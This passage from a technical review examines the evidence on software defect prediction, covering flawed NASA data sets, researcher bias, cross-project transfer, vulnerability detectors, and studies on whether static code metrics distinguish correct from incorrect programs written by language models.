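Some of the impossible values are easy to see. In two data sets, the first module has 1.1 lines of code. The team also gives the example of a module with a cyclomatic complexity of 128 and no executable lines, which can't be right because the 127 decisions this implies would need code to contain them.

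Duplicate records can inflate a predictor's test score. When ten-fold cross-validation splits the data at random, two identical records have a 90% chance of landing in different groups, so one is in the training data when the other is tested. A classifier that memorizes its training data would then get the tested record right without having learned anything general. In PC5, 92% of the records are duplicates, so a high score there could mean very little. Naive Bayes stores only summary statistics and can't memorize individual modules, so duplicates probably help it less than they help more flexible methods.

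Shepperd and colleagues think that whether researchers should delete duplicates depends on the purpose of the study. Two separate modules, especially short ones, can have the same metrics by chance. A company that wants to predict faults in its own software will keep meeting such modules, so removing them would make the test less realistic. But when researchers make a claim about software in general, keeping duplicates tends to make the predictor look better than it is. The team checked five articles in the field's leading journal, including the one by Menzies, Greenwald and Frank, and none reported removing duplicates.

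Records with the same metrics but opposite labels lower a classifier's measured accuracy, because it will always get one of each pair wrong. Deleting these pairs to clean the data removes some of the hardest cases, which the team warns can also make results too optimistic.

The choice of cleaning method greatly affects what data is left. In *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*, Gray, Bowes and colleagues (2011) applied their own procedure to 13 data sets and removed between 6% and 90% of the recorded values. Shepperd and colleagues proposed a different procedure, partly because the order of the steps affects how much data survives. The 2016 abstract of *The Jinx on the NASA software defect data sets* reports more errors in the data cleaned with this procedure.

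It isn't clear whether the errors made the early results too high or too low overall. Duplicates raise accuracy, while wrong values and contradictory labels probably lower it. The figures of 71% and 25% are therefore approximate, and small differences between classifiers on this data are even less reliable.

### Wrong labels and leaks from the future

Even if the metrics are right, the fault labels may be wrong. Hall and colleagues point out that developers often record faults poorly or not at all, and that more faults tend to appear after researchers have stopped counting. Kim Herzig, Sascha Just and Andreas Zeller read more than 7,000 bug-tracker reports from five open-source projects for a 2013 paper, *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*. A third of the reports filed as bugs led to something else, such as a new feature or a change to the documentation. On average, 39% of the files that the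 usual procedure would label as faulty had never had a bug.

Random mistakes in the labels make a predictor look worse than it is, because some of its correct predictions are counted as wrong. But the mistakes may not be random. Developers have more reasons to edit a large file, so a large file is more likely to be changed for a feature request that somebody filed as a bug. Line counts would then appear to predict faults when they partly predict how often people edit a file. In their study of revisions, Chowdhury and colleagues found that size is a good predictor of how often people edit code.

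Random splits also ignore time. Suppose a team releases version 3 of a program in January and users report bugs in it until December. A researcher who splits the modules of version 3 at random trains the predictor on some of these reports and tests it on the others. But none of the reports existed in January, when a warning would have been useful, so a developer could only have trained the predictor on version 2 and earlier.

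A random split can leak information quite directly. If one fix altered five files, the split may put four of them in the training data and the fifth in the test data. The predictor can then learn from files that developers fixed along with the test file, which often resemble it because they have related functions.

A fairer test is to train a model on earlier releases and predict faults in the next one. In the review by Hall and colleagues, such tests gave mixed results. One team reported good performance, while another found its models became less accurate on later releases and concluded that those releases needed different metrics. Accuracy from random splits is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of what a development team would see, even on its own project.

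### The effect of who runs the experiment

With so many conflicting results, it would help to know what makes one experiment report higher accuracy than another. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, collected 600 results from 42 studies and put them all on one scale, the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP is the number of faulty modules that a predictor flags, FN the faulty ones it misses, FP the clean ones it flags and TN the clean ones it leaves alone, then

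MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A coefficient of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative value means worse than guessing.

The team then estimated how much of the variation in this coefficient was associated with each feature of the experiment. The choice of classifier, which most of the experiments had set out to compare, accounted for 1.3%, while the research group accounted for 31%. The team concluded in the paper's abstract that it "matters more who does the work than what is done".

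Tantithamthavorn et al. (2015), in *Comments on "Researcher bias"*, objected that research groups tend to reuse the same data and metrics. A group that always works with easy data will get good results whether or not the group itself influences them. After allowing for this overlap, they found that the research group affected results less than the type of metrics did.

Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) answered in *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”* that the critics had used only the Eclipse results, 126 of the 600, from 7 of the 23 groups. Shepperd and his colleagues repeated the analysis on the 351 NASA results.

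| Factor | All results, factors together | All results, each factor alone | Eclipse only | NASA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| Data set | 11.2% | 31.0% | fixed | fixed |
| Metrics | 5.2% | 12.4% | 17.8% | fixed |
| Classifier | 1.3% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The second and third columns show why the two sides disagree. Taken alone, the research group and the data set each account for 31% of the variation. When a statistical model includes both, the team's method assigns any variation they share to the factor entered first, which was the research group. The drop from 31.0% to 11.2% for data sets therefore doesn't show that data matter less than researchers. The NASA-only analysis doesn't fully settle the question either, because "NASA" covers more than a dozen data sets and different groups may have chosen different ones.

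The critics are therefore right that 31% probably overstates the researchers' own influence. But the classifier accounts for less of the variation than the research group does in every column, and the NASA results suggest the group's influence can be substantial. Shepperd and colleagues accept that "research group" probably stands for many things, such as expertise and preferred methods of analysis. A team that knows one classifier well may tune it carefully and run the others on default settings. Shepperd's team recommends that researchers analyse results without knowing which method produced them, and that groups with different specialities run experiments together.

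### How accurate the predictors are

The same 600 results give a broad estimate of accuracy, and about 85% of them come from predictors that used only static metrics. The median coefficient in the 2014 analysis is 0.31, but results range from −0.50 to 0.99, and many are close to zero. The results did not improve significantly between 2002 and 2010.

The famous NASA result, which made defect prediction popular, shows about the same accuracy as the figures that led critics to doubt the method. Its recall of 71% and false-alarm rate of 25% give a coefficient of 0.30 when one module in ten is faulty.

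On a familiar project, static metrics can therefore be expected to reach an AUC somewhat above 0.7, or a correlation of about 0.3 when a tenth of the modules are faulty. Flaws in the data and in how researchers split it could mean that the true figure is higher or lower, though leaks from later data suggest that working developers would see lower accuracy. The early comparisons give little reason to think that the classifier limited accuracy. Machine learning has improved greatly since these experiments, but a stronger classifier would still receive the same few counts for each module.

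### Change history against code metrics

Developers can also use the history of changes to the code as information about faults. Measures of this history, called process metrics, include how often people have edited a file, how many have worked on it and how many bugs they have fixed in it.

Foyzur Rahman and Premkumar Devanbu compared code metrics with process metrics, such as those based on change history, in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (2013). They built predictors for 85 releases of 12 large open-source projects and found that code metrics were generally less useful, partly because a file's code metrics change little from one release to the next. A predictor based on them keeps flagging the same files, and these files had comparatively few faults for their size. Change history has less of this problem because it distinguishes a file that developers rewrote last month from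 one they haven't opened for years.

The evidence in Hall and colleagues' review is more mixed. Several studies found that past changes or past bugs predicted faults well, and one found that previous bug reports were the best predictor. But when the reviewers compared models across studies, those based on process metrics did worse than they had expected. Information about developers helped in one study and added little in another. Rahman and Devanbu's comparison deserves more weight because they tested code and process metrics on the same releases, while comparisons across studies are also affected by differences in software and method.

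Neither result helps much with a program that a language model has just written. The program has no earlier versions or bug reports, and one model wrote all of it within minutes. If a model edits an existing project, the files it changes do have a history, but that history describes the code that people wrote before the edit. A coding agent may also leave a log of its failed attempts and revisions, but the studies of human projects can't show whether such a log predicts faults the way a project's history does. Without a log, a developer checking a single new program can use only metrics computed from its text, the kind that did worse in the direct comparison.

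## Why predictors fail on projects they were not trained on

A defect predictor learns from modules whose faults have been recorded, and a new project has no such records. One solution is cross-project prediction, training the predictor on other projects and applying it to the new one. A check on code from a new AI model would have to work the same way, unless somebody first labelled a sample of that model's programs.

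### The 622-pair experiment

For *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Thomas Zimmermann and four colleagues collected 28 data sets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, several parts of Windows, Eclipse and two Apache projects. They trained a predictor on one data set and tested it on another, for 622 pairs in all. They counted a prediction as successful if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and accuracy is the share of all items labeled correctly. Only 21 of the 622 pairs, or 3.4%, succeeded.

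Predictors often miss this target on their own projects too. Of the six kinds of predictor that Zimmermann lists from a Microsoft team's tests within one project, only two had both precision and recall above 75%. The one based on code complexity had 79% precision but 66% recall. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) applied the same criterion to 86 software products. The best cross-project methods met it on 4 products, and the best classifier trained and tested on the same product met it on 11. Predictions are clearly worse on a new project, but the move accounts for less of the failure than the 3.4% figure suggests.

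The experiment also tests more than static metrics. Five of its six inputs describe the code's history, such as the share of lines that developers added or the number of bugs found before release. Only cyclomatic complexity per line comes from the program text.

A predictor trained on Firefox and tested on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. When the roles were reversed, precision was 0.54 and recall only 0.04, so the predictor missed nearly every faulty component in Firefox. Both programs are web browsers, but across all the project pairs tested, sharing a domain raised accuracy without significantly affecting precision or recall.

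Zimmermann leaves open the reason for this asymmetry, but another of the team's results suggests one. When the new project typically had more branches per line than the training project, recall tended to be higher and accuracy lower, and the opposite tended to hold when it had fewer. Swapping the two projects reverses the difference in branches per line, so a predictor that flags too much in one direction would flag too little in the other.

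### Two kinds of shift

Here are three invented projects with five functions each. The numbers are lengths in lines.

| Project | Sound functions | Faulty functions | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 15, 20 | 40, 60 | 20 |
| B | 40, 60, 80 | 160, 240 | 80 |
| C | 20, 40, 60 | 10, 15 | 20 |

A predictor trained on project A could learn to flag functions longer than 30 lines, which works perfectly there. On project B, the same threshold flags all five functions, so recall and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. A predictor trained on B might use a threshold of 120 lines, which flags nothing in A. The inputs have shifted between the projects, because an ordinary function in B would be very long in A.

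Rescaling repairs this. If x is a function's length and m is the median length in its project, both projects follow the rule

faulty if x / m > 1.5

and only m differs between them. Anyone can compute m for a new project without knowing which functions are faulty.

Project C has the same function lengths as A, but its faults are in the short functions, perhaps because those contain intricate arithmetic while the long ones only list settings. The relation between the metric and faults has shifted. The threshold from A therefore flags the functions of 40 and 60 lines, which are both sound, and misses both faulty ones. Dividing by the median changes nothing because C and A have the same median. Rescaling a single metric in this way keeps a project's functions in the same order, so it can't change the AUC, which is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. A developer could fix the predictor by reversing the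 ranking, but would need fault records from C to know that it needs reversing.

The relationship between code size and defects may differ between real projects. *Assessing the Early Bird Heuristic* (2021) describes two studies by one research team. In one study, the team found that smaller modules were the defective ones in two commercial projects, but in the other study it found that larger classes were more prone to defects. These results may not be exact opposites, because a small module can have more faults per line and still be less likely to contain any fault.

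The most useful metrics also vary between projects. *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction* (Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, 2009) lists the two or three metrics that best predicted faults in each of eight NASA data sets. No metric was listed for more than three of the eight. Part of this variation is due to chance, since many of the metrics contain nearly the same information and a small change in the data can change which one ranks highest.

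### Choosing similar training data

Turhan and colleagues also tested predictors on projects they were not trained on, using only static metrics. For each of seven NASA projects, they trained one Naive Bayes predictor on the other six projects and another on 90% of the project's own data, then tested both on the remaining 10%. Training on the other projects raised median recall from 75% to 97%, but also raised the median false-alarm rate from 29% to 64%. The team showed these figures to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none would accept so many false alarms.

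To fix this, they trained only on modules that resemble those in the new project. For each module to be checked, the method finds the ten modules in the other projects whose metrics are closest by straight-line distance. It pools these modules, removes duplicates and trains the predictor on what is left. The method requires the new project's metrics but none of its fault records. The table gives median recall and false-alarm rate for each project.

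| Project | All other projects | Nearest neighbours only | Own project |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM1 | 98% / 91% | 82% / 44% | 80% / 33% |
| MW1 | 90% / 68% | 68% / 33% | 50% / 26% |
| PC1 | 99% / 94% | 77% / 48% | 62% / 28% |
| KC1 | 94% / 60% | 65% / 24% | 82% / 35% |
| KC2 | 94% / 67% | 79% / 25% | 82% / 26% |
| KC3 | 81% / 27% | 65% / 18% | 80% / 21% |
| MC2 | 83% / 71% | 56% / 31% | 67% / 36% |

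The unfiltered predictor flagged almost everything in CM1 and PC1, much as the threshold from project A did in project B. Filtering reduced false alarms in all seven projects, but also reduced recall. Recall minus the false-alarm rate roughly measures how well a predictor separates faulty from sound modules, and a score of zero is no better than random flagging. By this measure, filtering helped in every project except KC3, and training on the project's own data beat filtering in every project except MW1.

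The team therefore recommends filtering only as a temporary measure until a company has its own fault records. It may not need many. In five of the seven projects, a predictor trained on 100 randomly chosen modules did as well as one trained on more, and the other two needed 200 and 300 modules. The researchers think simple counts contain so little information that a predictor can learn it all from a small sample.

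### Rescaling, transfer learning and the benchmark

Other researchers keep all the training data but adjust it. Ana Erika Camargo Cruz and Koichiro Ochimizu proposed taking the logarithm of each metric and shifting the values so that the projects' medians match. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original values, so this is nearly the same as dividing by the median in project B.

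Transfer learning is a general name for methods that adapt what a model learned in one setting to another. In defect prediction, Ying Ma and colleagues proposed giving more weight to training modules that look like the new project's. If k of a module's p metrics fall within the range found in the new project, its weight is

w = k / (p − k + 1)²

With 19 metrics, a module in range on all 19 has a weight of 19. If two are out of range, the weight drops to 17/9, or about 1.9, and if nine are out of range, it drops to 0.1. Jaechang Nam and colleagues used a more elaborate method, transfer component analysis, which combines the metrics into new ones chosen to make the two projects look alike.

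Herbold and colleagues compared 24 such approaches on five datasets. They excluded every version of the target project from the training data and included a simple baseline that pooled all the other projects without adjustment. After the article appeared online, Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that some methods had better average scores than others but worse ranks. The team traced this to their misreading of a statistics package's output and published new rankings in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017).

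Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling stayed in first place. The nearest-neighbour filter fell from second place to outside the leading group. Training and testing on the same project rose from the lower middle of the ranking to a close second, though random splits probably inflate its score. Only six of the approaches beat the unadjusted baseline, and seventeen did worse. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient for Naive Bayes with four kinds of training data.

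| Training data | Jureczko | NASA | AEEEM | NetGene | ReLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other projects, unadjusted | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Rescaled (Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Nearest neighbours (Turhan and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Weighted by similarity (Ma and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

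The gains are small, and on ReLink all three repairs made the predictions worse. Transfer component analysis has a result only for ReLink, where its coefficient was 0.25. It requires so much computation that a later attempt to run it on the Jureczko data, with 17,681 modules, hadn't finished after 48 hours on a computing cluster. Predictors trained on the project itself scored 0.36 on AEEEM, 0.51 on NetGene and 0.47 on ReLink. The gap is widest on NetGene, where the best of the four cross-project versions scored about half that.

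### Comparison with simple baselines

A developer could also rank the new project's modules by length and review the longest first, without any training data. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* (2018) compared this method with the published results of cross-project predictors on the same data sets. Ranking by length performed as well as or better than most of the predictors.

This result makes sense given the two kinds of shift. A ranking compares modules only with others in the same project, so a change of scale doesn't affect it. In the invented example, ranking by length puts the modules of A and B in the correct order but reverses the order for C. A complicated predictor could in principle do better by learning a relation that holds across projects, but few published predictors seem to have done so. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (2023)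 proposes a version of the size ranking as the standard baseline for all new predictors.

An even simpler baseline treats every module as faulty. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared this baseline with 26 approaches on three cost measures. Only one approach did significantly better, and only on one measure in one of two data collections. One of the measures weights a missed fault 15 times as heavily as a false alarm. In the Jureczko data, where 34% of modules are faulty, flagging everything scores 0.66 per module on this measure, where lower is better. A predictor with the 71% recall and 25% false-alarm rate from the famous NASA experiment would score 0.25 × 0.66 + 15 × 0.29 × 0.34, or about 1.6. The baseline wins largely because missed faults are weighted so heavily, and it is useless to a team that can't review everything.

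Work from 2026 has not solved the problem. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) cites a survey which found that data from other projects helps in some conditions and hurts in others, with no reliable way to tell in advance. *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (2026) still attributes significant losses to differences between projects, and proposes choosing a different set of classifiers for each module. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found no uniform relationship, in two large collections, between measures of a predictor's uncertainty and its performance on other projects, so high uncertainty may not reliably warn that a predictor is about to fail.

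### The same problem in vulnerability detectors

Researchers have also trained language models to detect vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker can exploit. These models take the code itself as input, so they could in principle use much more information than a few counts provide. Researchers usually report the models' results as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

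*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) found serious flaws in the data behind the high scores. Older data sets contained duplicate functions and many wrong labels, and they often put functions from the same fix in both the training and test data. The team built a cleaner set, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 other functions from 755 projects. It contains no exact copies, and all the test functions come from later changes than the training functions. The table shows results for StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model, on PrimeVul and on an older set, BigVul.

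| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% |

Accuracy hardly changes because fewer than 3% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that never flags anything is about 97% accurate.

Failure to transfer explains only part of this collapse, since training on PrimeVul itself recovers just 15 of the 65 points lost. Much of the rest probably comes from removing leaks and wrong labels, and from the lower share of vulnerable functions, which reduces precision. PrimeVul also splits its data by date, so a project can appear in both the training and test sets. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) gives a more direct comparison, citing earlier work in which detectors had an F1 of 49% on projects from their training data and 9.4% on new ones.

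The PrimeVul team also tested pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. This resembles a within-problem comparison, because both functions do nearly the same job. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, labelled both functions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88%.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier trained on 23 simple static metrics did about as well as the best language model tested. On PrimeVul, the classifier got an F1 of 20.3%, the language model 20.7%, and random guessing 4.4%. A single metric was enough to reach over 90% of the best model's score. When the team edited code to change a metric's value, the language models' predictions tended to move with it, which suggests that the models had learned much the same surface features that the metrics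 measure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results aren't evidence about what current ones can do.

Studies since PrimeVul disagree about how much of the problem better training data can solve. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), a model trained on BigVul was 78% accurate on BigVul but 52% accurate on a separate test set, where guessing would score about 50%. A model trained on TitanVul, the paper's own data set, scored 79% on the separate test set but only 58% on TitanVul. A high score on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to which detector will work on other data. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) tested detectors on code from later years and found that training them on more history did not consistently improve them.

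*Data and Context Matter* reports better generalization. Its own models had F1 scores of 91% and 95% on BigVul and still reached 87% and 89% on PrimeVul. These figures are so far above other results that they need careful checking. PrimeVul includes some functions from BigVul, so the training and test data could overlap. F1 also depends heavily on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 90% if half the functions are vulnerable, but only 33% if 2.7% are, as in PrimeVul's full test set.

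### Treating a new AI model as a new project

Code style differs between AI models and between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. A predictor fitted to one model's code may therefore fail on another's for the same reasons that a predictor trained on Internet Explorer failed on Firefox. This is an inference from how human and AI code differ, because no published study seems to have trained a defect predictor on human code and tested it on code written by AI models.

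There is evidence for both kinds of shift. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared large samples in Python and Java. The AI-written programs were on average about 7 lines and 64 tokens (words and symbols) shorter than the human ones, and they were simpler in structure and more repetitive. A length threshold set on human code would therefore tend to flag fewer of them. But the AI code did not always have fewer defects, as the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people in Python and about 22,000 more in Java. The models were also especially prone to certain errors, such as assigning the wrong value to a variable.

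*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs overall in model-written code, but on competition-level problems the model's solutions sometimes had critical structural problems that the human solutions did not. If models and humans make different kinds of mistakes, a metric that correlates with human mistakes may correlate only weakly with a model's.

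A predictor could transfer more easily from one AI model to another than from people to models, because many models learn from similar public code. But models still differ in ways that affect the metrics. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes far more comments than DeepSeek's R1, so a maintainability index threshold that suited one would be badly wrong for the other.

Rescaling would correct for a difference like that, and a developer can recompute the median for every checkpoint with almost no extra work. But rescaling can also hide a problem that appears during training. Suppose a checkpoint starts writing programs that are twice as long and far more often wrong. Dividing by the new median makes the lengths look normal, so the alarm flags the same share of programs as before. Developers who rescale should also track the raw values, because a sudden change in the median is a reason to look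 more closely.

The safer fix is to label some of the new model's programs. If the NASA results carried over, 100 to 300 labeled programs might be enough, a small share of the thousands that a training run produces each round. But the labels would have to come from hidden tests or careful review. And if only one program in ten is faulty, a sample of 100 would contain about ten faulty ones, too few to tell reliably whether the relation between a metric and faults has changed.

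## Whether metrics separate right from wrong in model-written code

The most direct way to test static metrics on model-written code is to run tests on programs a model wrote and compare the metrics of those that pass with the metrics of those that fail. Sepidband and colleagues did this with 53 metrics, and Huang and colleagues did it with 65,663 programs. The failing code is longer and more complex in some of their comparisons, and the passing code is in others. Most of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the mix of tasks and models.

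### Predicting passes from 53 metrics

Sepidband's team gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 3.1 problems from three collections. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, and MBPP has basic problems, mostly with one-line descriptions. The team also used 561 programming puzzles from LeetCode. In addition, it tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 more practical tasks that use many software libraries.

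For each model and collection, the team computed the 53 metrics for every program and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from the metrics whether a program passes its tests. They evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation and tried four methods of selecting the most useful metrics.

GPT-4o solved 89% of the HumanEval problems, so guessing "correct" every time would be right 89% of the time. The highest accuracy the paper reports, also for GPT-4o on HumanEval, is 92.1%, about 3 points higher, and the team takes it as evidence of a strong correlation. The table compares the best accuracy for each model and collection with the accuracy of always guessing "correct" or always guessing "wrong", whichever is higher. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the better guess is "wrong".

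| Collection | Model | Constant guess | Best accuracy from metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 89% ("correct") | 92.1% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% ("correct") | 68.3% |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 | 68% ("correct") | 71.4% |
| MBPP | GPT-4o | 68–70% ("correct") | 74.0% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% ("correct") | 64.5% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 | 55% ("correct") | 66.2% |
| LeetCode | GPT-4o | 91–92% ("correct") | 89.7% |
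| LeetCode | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% ("correct") | 81.4% |
| LeetCode | Llama 3.1 | 66% ("correct") | 69.3% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-4o | 72% ("wrong") | 72.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | o3-mini | 62% ("wrong") | 59.5% |

The constant guesses are approximate because they use pass rates from a later experiment in the same paper, and two runs of GPT-4o gave slightly different rates. The right-hand column slightly overstates how well the metrics perform because it shows the best of five results for each row.

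Even so, the metrics beat the constant guess by more than ten percentage points in only two of the eleven rows, both for weaker models. They gain about three to six points in four rows, make almost no difference in two, and do worse in three. The gain for GPT-4o on HumanEval is about five programs out of 164, which could easily be chance. Using all 53 metrics instead of a selection was sometimes much worse. For o3-mini on BigCodeBench-Hard, accuracy with all 53 was 43%, lower than a coin toss, probably because a formula with 53 inputs can fit the quirks of a hundred or so training programs.

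The metrics may still contain information even if a predictor that uses them only ties with the constant guess. In the earlier example of a defect predictor, even the most suspicious modules had only a 40% chance of a fault. A predictor that gave each module its likelier label would therefore call them all clean and score the same as a constant guess, although its ranking would still help a reviewer. The ranking's value would show up in the AUC but not in the accuracy.

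The team took the LeetCode tests from the examples in the problem descriptions, which the models could read before they wrote their code. Programs counted as "correct" if they passed these visible tests, so some of them may be wrong.

### Failing code can be more complex or less

Sepidband's team also compared the typical metrics of passing and failing programs. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 failed, their code tended to be longer and to have higher Halstead length. When GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, its code tended to be simpler on several metrics, perhaps because it left out required details. A rule that flags GPT-4o's longest programs could therefore flag GPT-3.5 Turbo's passing programs more often than its failing ones. The predictor from project A had the same problem on project C in the earlier example.

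The useful metrics also varied between collections. On HumanEval, failing programs had deeper nesting and more comparisons than passing ones for all three models. On MBPP, failing programs had more distinct words and more hard-coded numbers, and on LeetCode they had more hard-coded numbers and higher Halstead values.

Different metrics can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. In the earlier even-digits example, the wrong program has about twice the Halstead effort of the right one but simpler control flow. It puts its loop and condition into one list comprehension, so it takes 5 lines and has no nested blocks, while the right program takes 8 lines and has a condition inside a loop. Both make the same three decisions, so each has a cyclomatic complexity of 4. With 53 metrics to choose from, a researcher will nearly always find one that rates the wrong program in a particular pair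 as more complex.

### An experiment in repairing code

The second half of the study used the metrics to help models fix their mistakes. For each collection, the team found the five metrics that most influenced the formula's predictions. When a program failed, they told the model that its code was incorrect and asked for a new version with different values for those five metrics. They repeated this up to five times. For comparison, they asked the models to try again using prompts that didn't mention any metrics.

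| Collection | Model | First attempt | After retries without metrics | After retries with metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 89% | 91% | 95% |
| LeetCode | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 82% | 85% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-4o | 28% | 31% | 34% |

Mentioning the metrics helped, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval. But the experiment used tests that GPT-4o wrote for each problem, not the metrics, to identify which programs were wrong and needed another attempt.

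The prompt also asked only for "different values", without saying whether they should be higher or lower. A model could comply by trying another approach, which may succeed whether or not the old metrics were a sign of trouble. Asking for changes to five randomly chosen metrics would have tested this, but the team compared their method only with plain retries. The experiment therefore supports using metrics to get a model to try something else, but gives little evidence that they separate correct code from incorrect code.

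### Passing and failing code from 73 models

Huang's team used many more programs, taken from LiveCodeBench's public archive. The archive holds solutions by 73 models to as many as 1,055 contest problems, each labelled easy, medium or hard. The team measured one solution for each model and problem and recorded whether it had passed LiveCodeBench's tests.

With all the programs pooled, those that passed were longer on average and had more comments and blank lines than those that failed. Models with higher pass rates also tended to write longer code with more branches. Some of the short failures may be unfinished programs. Passing programs also had a higher maintainability index, but this may be partly due to their extra comments.

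The result is different when programs are compared within one model and one level of difficulty. For the best model from each of ten organisations, the paper gives the average length of all its programs and of only those that passed. If the average for passing programs is lower, the failing programs were longer on average. The table shows five of the ten models, with lengths in source lines.

| Model | Easy: all / passing | Medium: all / passing | Hard: all / passing |
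|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.8 / 12.8 | 25.0 / 23.9 | 47.8 / 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 / 12.6 | 24.3 / 23.4 | 46.3 / 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.9 / 9.9 | 18.9 / 18.1 | 30.2 / 27.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 11.0 / 11.0 | 25.5 / 24.7 | 45.3 / 45.9 |
| Mistral Large | 12.2 / 11.8 | 19.2 / 18.1 | 25.7 / 32.3 |

On medium problems, failing programs were longer than passing ones for all ten models. On hard problems, this held for all but Grok 3 Mini and Mistral Large. Mistral Large wrote the shortest code for hard problems, and its passing programs were clearly longer than its average. This fits the idea that a weaker model often fails by writing too little code, as GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to. But Huang and colleagues caution that weaker models have few passing programs on hard problems, so those averages are less reliable.

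The same comparison isn't possible for cyclomatic complexity because the paper's two sets of averages are inconsistent. On easy problems, the average for the model Kimi-k1.6 drops from 8.9 to 4.0 when failing programs are excluded, while the average length stays at about 10 lines. For both complexity averages to be correct, the failing programs would need an implausible number of branches for their length.

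Huang's team also divided the counts by program length. For passing solutions by Qwen3-235B, the checking tool Pylint reported 5.2 problems per program on easy tasks and 13.9 on hard ones, most of them about style. Per 100 lines, the number fell from 46 to 34. Maintainability problems reported by SonarQube, another checking tool, rose from 0.6 to 2.4 per program but only from 5.6 to 5.8 per 100 lines. The model's cyclomatic complexity, a measure of branching, was 41 per 100 lines on easy tasks, 47 on medium ones and 35 on hard ones.

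Programs for hard tasks therefore get more warnings mainly because they are longer. Some differences between models remain after adjusting for length. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, for example, had between 83 and 95 Pylint warnings per 100 lines at every level, while most of the other models had fewer than 10. But the length-adjusted figures cover only passing programs, so they can't show whether a high density of warnings or branches is a sign of wrong code.

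The team repeated its analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models. The link between passing and longer code was weaker there, and models with higher pass rates tended to produce code with fewer warnings. A metric chosen on one benchmark could easily behave differently on another.

### Complexity of the code a model is given

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more negative result in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They report that, when length is held constant, classical complexity metrics do not correlate consistently with how well language models perform. The result is easy to misread because the team measured code that a model received as input, not code that it wrote.

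The team asked DeepSeek-V3 to repair 271 faulty programs, translate 535 programs from Python to C, and predict the output of 162 HumanEval programs for a given input. For each task, they computed the metrics of the program in the prompt and compared them with the model's success rate. The table shows the partial correlations, which hold length constant. A negative value means the model did worse when the metric was higher, and a dash means the result wasn't statistically significant.

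| Metric | Repair | Translation | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | – | −0.73 | −0.67 |
| Halstead difficulty | −0.93 | −0.70 | – |
| Maintainability index | – | – | −0.72 |
| Cognitive complexity | – | – | – |

"No consistent correlation" is a fair description of this table, though some correlations do appear. Five of the twelve results are significant, and Halstead difficulty is associated with failure in two of the three tasks. The result for the maintainability index is odd because the model did worse on code with a higher index, which is supposed to be clearer.

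The method makes the correlations hard to interpret. The team sorted the programs by a metric, divided them into about ten groups, and correlated the groups' average success with their median metric values. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual programs, as it did in the 1984 study that Landman and colleagues discuss. With about ten points, a correlation must be roughly 0.65 or stronger to be significant, so the table could show only strong correlations, with dashes everywhere else. The team tried nine, ten and eleven groups and reported the strongest significant result, which makes false positives more likely.

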